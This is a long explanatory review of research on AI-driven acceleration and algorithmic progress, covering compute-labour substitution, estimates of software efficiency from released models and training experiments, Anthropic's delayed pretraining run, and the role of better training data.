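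To estimate *σ*, they gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. They looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used when compute became cheaper relative to wages. In their baseline specification, *σ* is 2.58, which implies that companies use about 28% more compute per employee when wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. At that value, compute and labour would be good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not prevent acceleration.

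Their second specification counts experiments instead of computation. It divides research compute by the compute used for training, because researchers may need to test a method on something close to the size of the latest models. The estimate of *σ* falls to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

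The two results differ because the price of computation and the price of an experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Computation became much cheaper, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as if they were substituting it for labor. But frontier models grew so quickly that a frontier-size experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if they could not replace the experiments with more labor.

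Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu did not observe research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in this ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it may have changed. The assumption is a bigger problem for the second specification, because it fixes the number of frontier experiments by construction and puts the same compute series on both sides of the regression. The baseline estimate also falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, it falls from above the critical value to just below it, at 0.89.

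Forethought accepts that fixed hardware would slow AI research but expects workarounds. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so AI researchers could keep fitting more experiments onto the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's second specification this does not help, because the same improvements also raise the standard for a frontier model, and experiments have to keep pace with that standard. Whitfill and Wu do allow researchers to extrapolate from smaller experiments, but a fixed ability to extrapolate leaves the condition for acceleration unchanged, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at it. The disagreement depends mainly on how much researchers can learn about large models from small ones.

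Tasks that only people can do could impose a similar limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates how much research would be possible with unlimited effective compute if AI could do only a share *α* of research tasks. For *L* human researchers, the maximum is

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here *σ* measures how easily one research task can replace another, and is below 1. If *σ* is 0.5, automating half of all tasks can raise research capacity at most fourfold. Automating 90% raises the limit to 100-fold, and automating 99% raises it to 10,000-fold, so automating the last few tasks raises the limit much more than automating the first few.

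Well below these limits, the benefit of better AI depends on how much of the research it does. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) finds that the short-run effect of a small improvement in machines is proportional to their share of research spending. If AI and other equipment account for 30% of spending, making them 10% more productive speeds up progress by about 3%. That share shrinks if machines improve without taking on new tasks, because people's time becomes the scarce input.

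Cunningham and colleagues describe how such limits could produce a temporary growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computation by a factor of ten raises overall efficiency by a factor of about 1.8. Even cutting it to zero would only double efficiency, and progress would then slow until AI could help with the other process.

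### How strong the loop is now

Forethought's argument that *r* is probably above 1 starts from the pace of software progress. By one estimate, the efficiency of training language models doubles about every eight months. By a less formal estimate, the cost efficiency of running them doubles every 3.6 months, though some of that gain comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settles on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running, and judges that efficiency is probably growing faster than the research effort needed to sustain that pace.

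If efficiency doubles every six months, it improves fourfold each year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input, including experimental compute, triples every year. Together, these rates give an *r* of about 1.26. But they assume that efficiency also only triples each year, which makes *r* exactly 1. They also list estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would put *r* between 0.4 and 2.1. Even the lower figures may be too high for a company with fixed hardware, if part of the measured progress depended on ever larger training runs.

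The futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In a September 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argued that real research is harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. Without human help, OpenAI's models succeeded 86% of the time on the company's internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, but autonomous research would require long chains of much harder tasks.

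Naam and Forethought are partly answering different questions. Naam's multiple applies to a loop in which people still direct the work, while Forethought asks what would happen once they no longer need to. They still disagree to some extent, because Naam expects AI to do research autonomously at some point but doubts that this would overcome diminishing returns without a major conceptual breakthrough.

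Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to estimate the shortfall. They multiply *r* by the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and then by 6.5, the points gained per unit of the natural logarithm of effective compute. The loop sustains itself if the result exceeds 1. With *r* = 1, each point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point if AI had made no difference at the start. On those figures, the loop would need to be almost twice as strong to sustain itself.

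Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, whose respondents said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that gain is only 2% to 4% per point, so the loop would have to be 3.6 to 7 times stronger. Naam's range of five to ten corresponds to a productivity gain of roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times, so it is reasonable if staff greatly overestimate how much AI helps them.

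The threshold is just as uncertain. If *r* were 2, each point would need to add only about 8%, and the fourfold figure would already be enough. An average since early 2025 could also understate the loop's current strength, because Cunningham and colleagues see evidence that each point has recently been adding more.

### The effect of delaying a training run

These models can also estimate what would happen if a company held back one input while the others kept growing. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the large initial training run) for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved the start from November to January to improve security and alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision.

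In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay in training postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the length of the delay. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues, and it is plausible only if discovery depends very little on when a particular training run begins. Researchers can keep running experiments with help from existing models. If software efficiency doubles every six months, a run that starts six weeks late uses methods about 17% more efficient. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the resulting model would score about one point higher on the capabilities index for the same computation, which would recover part of the lost time.

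The delay would matter more if researchers needed the new model to learn which methods work at its scale, or if they expected it to do much of their research. Lifland's estimates for a different policy show how important the second possibility could be. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The two policies are not exactly comparable, because the waiting period would apply to every new model and the pretraining delay happens only once. But the waiting period directly slows the loop in which better AI does research, most of which would continue if a training run were late.

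Anthropic's staffing changes could also affect discovery. Mathur reports that the company has already moved dozens of technical employees to security and alignment work, mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, and is moving more than 100 others. If those people would otherwise have been developing better training methods, their absence could slow capability growth more than the six-week delay.

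## Statistical estimates from released models

Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration depends heavily on how fast software efficiency improves. Most estimates of that speed come from comparing released models. Researchers need to know when each model came out, how capable it is and how much compute was used to train it, but many companies do not publish their training compute.

In a 2026 Epoch AI review, Anson Ho sorts the estimates by method. Some researchers track how the compute needed to reach a fixed score changes over time. Others fit an equation that relates performance to compute and date.

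### Tracking the compute needed for a fixed score

Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, applied the first method to models from 2023 to 2025, using scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score threshold, he picked out the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had needed, then drew a line through them. The slope shows how fast the compute requirement fell. The median across thresholds was a 16-fold fall each year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was 57-fold.

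Estimates for individual thresholds range from about twofold a year to 30,000-fold. The highest comes from six models released within seven months, during which the line fell about 330-fold, and extrapolates that pace to a full year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an even more extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements fell fivefold every month, they would fall about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year.

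Scher repeated the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model after a critic objected that these two models drove the results. The critic argued that their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model that matched them would look impressive. Without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and the critic withdrew the claim that the two models were the main cause. The method also measures how little compute later developers need to catch up, which may differ from how fast better methods raise the best score.

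### Fitting an equation

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used the second method. It collected more than 400 language models that were released between 2012 and 2023 and had been tested on standard collections of text. About 231 of these models came with all the necessary information. The approach follows Epoch AI's earlier study of image recognition, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. That study estimated that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

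The starting point is a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the loss that would remain no matter how much developers scaled up the model and the text, and the other letters are constants. A larger model shrinks the second term, and more text shrinks the third. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*.

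To add progress over time, Ho and colleagues replace *N* and *D* with effective quantities that grow with the release date:

N_eff = N·e^(gt) and D_eff = D·e^(ht)

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *g* and *h* are the rates at which developers learn to use parameters and text more efficiently. If *g* is 0.5, a model released two years later performs as if it had 2.7 times as many parameters. The compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g + h) years.

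They compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fitting. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 6.1 months, and pooling results from different versions gives 7.5. They summarise the finding as about eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain each year, with an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. A fixed-score check on two reference models gave halving times of 12 and 17 months.

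Extrapolating the pooled rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call this naive, since they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Nobody trained a huge language model with 2014 methods, so there is no direct comparison. The equation also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which training experiments give reason to doubt.

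Discovery may be less even than the smooth growth in the equation suggests. Ho and colleagues separately estimated the effect of the transformer, a neural network design introduced in 2017, and found it equivalent to using about ten times as much compute. That is 23% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of average progress. They also tested whether the rate of progress changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. They did not consider this strong evidence of an acceleration, and they had too little data to detect a small one.

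### Dividing the credit

Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years. Multiplying that by the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58% of the rise and algorithms for 42%.

Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing up a joint result, to attribute the improvement from one model to another. An analyst adds the changes one at a time, in every possible order, and measures how much each improves performance. A change's Shapley value is its average contribution across those orders. In the earlier example where a method's share was 27% or 44% depending on the order, its Shapley share is 35%. This is a reasonable compromise, but the data don't show that it is more correct than the other two figures.

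The table shows three of the comparisons. The oldest model is a recurrent network, an early design for processing text in sequence. The rows do not add up exactly because the table rounds figures and omits small effects.

| Comparison | Larger models and more data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 57% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 76% | 24% |
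| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Across their comparisons, Ho and colleagues credit scaling with 60% to 95% of the gains and algorithms with 5% to 40%. The algorithms' share is smaller in later comparisons, but they found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed. They think the most likely explanation for the smaller share is that spending on compute rose faster.

The share also depends on the total it is measured against. The 42% is a share of the growth in effective compute, while the percentages in the table are shares of the improvement in predicting text.

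### When compute and date rise together

Both calculations require the equation to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time, which is difficult because newer models almost always use more compute. Suppose the leading model used 10^22 FLOP in 2020, each year's successor used ten times as much, and scores rose by 15 points a year, from 100 in 2020 to 145 in 2023. An analyst could not tell how many of each year's points came from the tenfold increase in compute and how many from better methods, because any two numbers that add up to 15 would fit the data perfectly.

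| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Points per year from better methods | Yearly fall in compute needed for a fixed score | Predicted score of a 10^22 FLOP model in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | None | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.2-fold | 115 |
| 5 | 10 | 100-fold | 130 |

The analyst needs a model that departs from the trend, such as a small one trained in 2023, for which the three explanations predict different scores. Adding more models that follow the trend would not help. Real datasets contain some models that depart from it, but too few for a precise answer, which Ho and colleagues list among the limitations of their study.

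*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the effect of compute from families of models that a developer trained at different sizes with the same methods and data. Only three families had enough data: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. On the paper's capability scale, a model gains 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Frontier models gain a further 0.297 units a year that compute does not explain. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

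That result depends on which model family is used to estimate the slope. LLaMA 2 alone gives fourfold a year, LLaMA 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the uncertainty range across the three families is 1- to 50-fold. The estimate also depends on the method. Estimating the slope from all models at once gives only 2.7- to 3.5-fold, because this attributes some of the benefit of newer methods to compute. An ordinary regression on compute and date gives 20-fold, and tracking fixed capability levels gives a median of about tenfold.

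The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much progress came from better methods. Frontier models improved by about 0.55 units a year in total, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year, a little over half, with compute held fixed. The plausible range for methods is 0.1 to 0.5 units, or from less than a fifth of the total to about nine-tenths.

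### Differences between developers

Ho and colleagues' equation gives every developer equally good methods on a given date. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, relax that assumption. They gathered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted the equation

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

The score *y* is the fraction of questions a model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, corrected for guessing. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On the right, *c* is training compute, *δ* is an effect shared by all models released in the same period, *ν* is an effect for each developer, and *ε* is the remainder for each model.

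Mertens and colleagues conclude that training compute explains 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier. They attribute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, to compute. For GPT-4.5, the best in the last period, the share is 88%. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute.

The change between those two models is more informative about growth. The log-odds rose by 2.5, with compute contributing 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two developers 0.3. The remaining −1.3 arises because GPT-4.5 was inefficient compared with OpenAI's other models. Compute therefore explains more than the whole improvement, partly because the comparison ends with an unusually compute-intensive model. Outsiders also estimated the compute figures for large proprietary models, but scaling remained the main source of frontier growth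 when Mertens and colleagues excluded those models.

Among all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and shared progress explains between 3% and 10% depending on the sample. These percentages describe differences among models, not shares of growth over time. Suppose the training compute of released models is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP in each of two years, and methods become three times as efficient between the two years. Compute then explains about 93% of the differences in effective compute among the models, but none of the growth from one year to the next, because the distribution of training compute has not changed. Compute can explain most of the differences among models even when better methods are driving progress, because it varies so widely among models released at the same time.

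Methods matter much more away from the frontier. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% and found that its training compute fell 50-fold. Shared progress and developers' own advantages contributed about equally to this drop. When small developers were included, training compute fell close to 8,000-fold. Some of these savings may come from distillation.

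The regression also cannot easily separate discovery from diffusion between developers. Some developers get the same performance with up to 61 times less compute than others, which Mertens and colleagues interpret as evidence of proprietary techniques. If a rival learns one of those techniques, part of the advantage becomes shared progress, so the shared effect can grow without any new discovery.

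They estimate that shared progress was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or about 3.5-fold a year between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last. That is close to Ho and colleagues' figure, but the estimate is fragile. All of the gain appears between the first and second periods. The coefficients also imply a gain of only about 2.2-fold among major developers, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain, but about 50-fold among the larger half of those developers' models.

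### Whitfill's criticism

Adding developers to the equation does not account for companies choosing how much compute to use. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this choice depends on how good their methods are. A company with excellent methods might release a leading model without using much data or compute. A smaller model would then perform nearly as well as a larger one for reasons the dataset does not record, so the equation would underestimate the benefit of scaling and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

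In the invented example, this is the same as choosing too low a number in the first column. If the small model from 2023 came from an exceptionally skilled developer, its score of 115 or 130 would reflect that developer's skill more than three years of general progress.

The equation could also underestimate algorithmic progress. If the companies with the best methods also have the largest datasets, it will attribute to scaling some of the gains that came from better methods. Whitfill simulated both biases using the dates and dataset sizes in Ho and colleagues' data. When true progress was 45% a year, the equation's estimate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and the quality of methods, and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed methods vary between companies.

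Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. In experiments that hold methods fixed, the exponent on data is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimate 0.04. Their rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, efficiency would grow by about 12% a year, and compute needs would halve every six years instead of every eight months.

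Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already offered one, that about 80% of their models with known compute fall in a range where competing scaling laws have similar slopes, which makes the exponent hard to estimate. Whitfill recommends running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding something that changed companies' compute without affecting their methods.

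### The range of estimates

Anson Ho, a joint first author of the criticized study, accepts in Epoch AI's review that the criticism is potentially "devastating". He still thinks that efficiency improves several-fold a year, because different approaches give estimates of that size. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Ho lists its estimate as threefold a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40. The paper's model assumes that investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress, so it does not treat the two as independent.

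*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three sources that imply halving times of six to eight months: Ho and colleagues' study, Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and an analysis of the falling price of running models.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Several of the studies draw on Epoch AI's compute data, and newer models tend to be larger in all of them, so a shared bias could push their results in the same direction. Fixed-score estimates are somewhat more independent because they do not rely on the exponent that Whitfill questions. Ho also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that was trained with the same amount of compute and scored substantially higher on a broad knowledge test. He calculates a gain of two- to fivefold a year from that comparison, although a commenter on Scher's analysis suggests that gpt-oss-20b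 may have learned from a larger model. Together, these results make a gain of only 12% a year unlikely, but they cannot distinguish a threefold annual gain from a 20-fold one.

Epoch AI has collected estimates of software progress in pretraining, with error bars that run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess for all training, including the stages after pretraining, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as the International AI Safety Report estimates, his best guess implies that software progress would account for 59% of the growth in effective compute. Across his interval, the share would be 30% to 71%. None of these methods can reliably separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data.

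### Training after pretraining

The estimates are least reliable for reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run, which developers use to make reasoning models. Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded this training. The capability scores in later studies reflect some of the resulting gains, but developers publish too little about the compute involved to establish a trend. Epoch AI found only one estimate of the yearly rate of improvement, an informal and unexplained figure of threefold from Anthropic. It also lists an estimate that early reasoning models' gains on science and mathematics tests were equivalent to using about ten times the compute, but this one-off comparison doesn't show how quickly the methods have improved since.

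Reasoning models also use much more compute when they answer questions, so training compute no longer accounts for all the compute behind their performance. Two models trained with the same amount of compute could score differently because one spends longer on each problem. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models for this reason. When they added these models back, frontier progress depended less on training compute, although scaling was still the largest contributor.

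## Training experiments

Researchers who train their own models can change one thing and keep the rest the same, which isn't possible when comparing released models, so they can be more confident about what caused an improvement. Because training is expensive, they can only use models far smaller than commercial ones, which makes it less certain that the improvement would be the same size at the frontier.

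Hans Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, ran experiments of this kind for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to find the methods behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated for 2012 to 2023.

### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older alternative and retuned the learning rate (how far each training step changes the parameters). They then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

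| Newer component | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for updating parameters | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

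These gains do not multiply. When the researchers reverted four components together to approximate the original 2017 transformer, the individual results implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage, but the researchers measured a 7.9-fold advantage.

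The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T because the old engine does not suit the newer parts, so a mechanic who tested each part this way would overestimate how much each one contributed. The contributions of individual methods therefore do not add up to the total, as they would need to in a decomposition.

Gundlach and colleagues also used other studies' estimates for improvements they could not easily test. They allowed a factor of 3 for better datasets, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units, and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a 290-fold gap unexplained.

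### Gains that grow with scale

The next experiments compared designs across a range of sizes. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters on the same collection of web text, and fitted a curve to each design:

L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α)

*L* is the loss, *C* is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of compute could remove. The exponent *α* was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a transformer close to the original design and 0.093 for the modern one. The two transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate, so the smaller changes since 2017 give a roughly constant advantage. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind as compute increases. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain changes with training compute.

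Epoch AI's review reads two points off these results. At 10^15 FLOP the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM is 6.3-fold, and at 3 × 10^16 FLOP it is 26-fold. Compute is 30 times higher at the second point and the gain is about 4.1 times higher, so the gain grows in proportion to compute raised to the power

ln(26/6.3) / ln(30) ≈ 0.42

The fitted exponents give a similar value, 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39. If developers adopt the transformer and then increase training compute 4.1-fold a year without new ideas, the gain over the LSTM grows by a factor of 4.1^0.42, or about 1.8, each year. An analyst who uses the LSTM as the baseline would report algorithmic progress of 1.8-fold a year, although the only discovery happened at the start.

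Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the compute frontier in 2023. At that scale, they can account for a total gain of 3,360 times.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Smaller improvements, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

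The first two rows, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Rebalancing refers to a change in how developers were advised to use extra compute. Researchers had recommended spending most of it on a larger model, but in 2022 they shifted more of it to additional training text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction using a published scaling law; they did not train models to measure it. By their formula, the correction is worth about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at the 2023 frontier and 18-fold at 10^24, so following the old guidance wasted little compute until training runs became very large.

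The first preprint, from November 2025, put the gain by 2023 at 6,930-fold, and the abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* in the 2026 ICML programme still gives that number. Ho and colleagues' figure is 6.5 times the newer total of 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, many small innovations or errors in their own exponents could explain the difference.

### Dividing the credit between discovery and scaling

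When a method's gain grows with scale, the share of progress attributed to it depends on whether the change of method or the increase in compute is counted first. For the transformer, the difference is large. If a developer moves from an LSTM trained with 10^15 FLOP to a transformer trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP, then by Epoch AI's reading, effective compute in LSTM terms rises 780-fold. This is the 30-fold increase in training compute multiplied by the transformer's 26-fold gain at the larger scale.

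| Order of counting | Credit to the transformer | Credit to extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer first, then compute | 6.3-fold (28%) | 124-fold (72%) |
| Compute first, then transformer | 26-fold (49%) | 30-fold (51%) |

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the reference method. In the example where compute grows 4.1-fold a year and nobody has a new idea, effective compute measured against an LSTM rises 7.4-fold a year, and 29% of that growth on a logarithmic scale looks algorithmic. Measured against an ordinary transformer, effective compute rises 4.1-fold a year and none of the growth is algorithmic. Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison for a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency gain of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2 relative to ordinary transformers. A forecaster could therefore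 correctly extend the LSTM trend for many years without expecting any improvement over today's methods.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first preprint's figures to estimate how much progress there would have been without growth in compute. With actual compute growth, efficiency rises 21,400-fold by 2025, doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it rises only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and this slower rate depends almost entirely on the one-off switch to the transformer.

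Scale may also affect which discoveries people make. A method that helps mainly at large scale can look useless in a small experiment, so researchers may discard it unless they have enough compute to see its benefit. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that researchers would notice immediately. On this view, more compute makes existing discoveries more valuable and future ones easier to find. Holding back algorithmic progress would also be difficult while training runs kept growing.

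### How far the results can be trusted

The experiments are tiny by commercial standards. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 frontier. Claiming that a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is about 1,300 times as efficient as an LSTM requires an even longer extrapolation, because it means estimating how well an LSTM would do with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 100 million times the compute of any LSTM in the study.

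Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated total gain over that distance. If Gundlach and colleagues keep the loss they measured at 10^16 FLOP and change the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If they change the gap without fixing the curve to a measured point, the range is 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress in these checks, so that finding is more reliable than the estimate of the total gain.

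Better tuning could also change the slopes. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, and few have tried the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough search at every size might find LSTM settings that scale better. A similar case is stochastic gradient descent, which many researchers considered far inferior for transformers until others found settings that closed much of the gap.

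The experiments may have underestimated scale-dependence elsewhere. Forethought points to two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute and exceeds the constant twofold gain in the table. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but both suggest that the 88% share is too low.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used somewhat larger models to test whether the benefits of algorithmic methods depend on scale. They distinguished compute-independent methods, which help about equally at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the team chose methods that recurred across model families and that it had the resources to test, which ruled out mixture-of-experts.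 They added each method to a baseline version of GPT-2 at two sizes, trained every model for 50,000 steps and compared how quickly the models reached a given loss.

| Change to the baseline | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
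| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two methods, which reduce the computation a model needs to relate distant parts of a text, made training less efficient in the small model and had little effect in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues interpret this as the expected pattern for compute-dependent methods. However, the larger model's figures are hard to reconcile with their own definition of gain. Both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline within the same number of steps, so their gains should have been 1 or above.

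The supposedly compute-independent methods also depended on scale, but they helped less as the model grew. Their combined gain fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, these methods would contribute almost nothing at the frontier, and the total would depend even more on a few methods like the transformer. The decline may not continue, because two model sizes cannot establish a trend and 50,000 training steps is far short of the roughly 600,000 the full-size model needs. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that AI could keep improving under hardware restrictions. Their results support this for small models, but the shrinking gains make it less certain for large ones.

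Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, they found that combining methods nearly multiplied their individual gains. Multiplying the gains of the three methods in the last row gives 3.65 for the small model and 1.92 for the larger one, close to the measured values. How much methods overlap may therefore depend on which ones researchers combine.

FlashAttention shows a different limitation of the compute-equivalent gain. It reorganises the same calculations to suit the chip's memory, so it saves hardly any operations. But it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes in the small model and from 484 to 320 minutes in the larger one. A developer with a fixed number of chips could use the time saved to train a bigger model, and an outside observer would count the bigger model as scaling.

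### Better data

None of these experiments varied the training data. Epoch AI argues in its review that changes in design look too small to explain the highest estimates of software progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress each year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient, but the two designs do not seem different enough to explain a gain that large.

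In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) attributes most of the difference to data. He observes that Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training set-up as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2's training data was mostly lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's dataset was larger and included a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge also cites the revenue of the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which was around $1 billion each and, as far as he could tell, came mostly from large AI developers. The developers pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and buy replicas of popular websites in which models can practise tasks.

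Millidge compares the result to coaching a child for an exam. The coached child does better than an equally able child who has never studied, but mainly on the kinds of questions on the exam. Llama 2 may still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008. If he is right, some of the improvement on benchmarks comes from training that more closely matches the tests, and a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index would overstate the growth in general ability.

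He offered this as an opinion from experience and proposed testing it by training models with 2022 and 2025 methods on both 2022 and 2025 data, using the same compute each time. A year later, Patel and Han (2026) ran a larger version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better training recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

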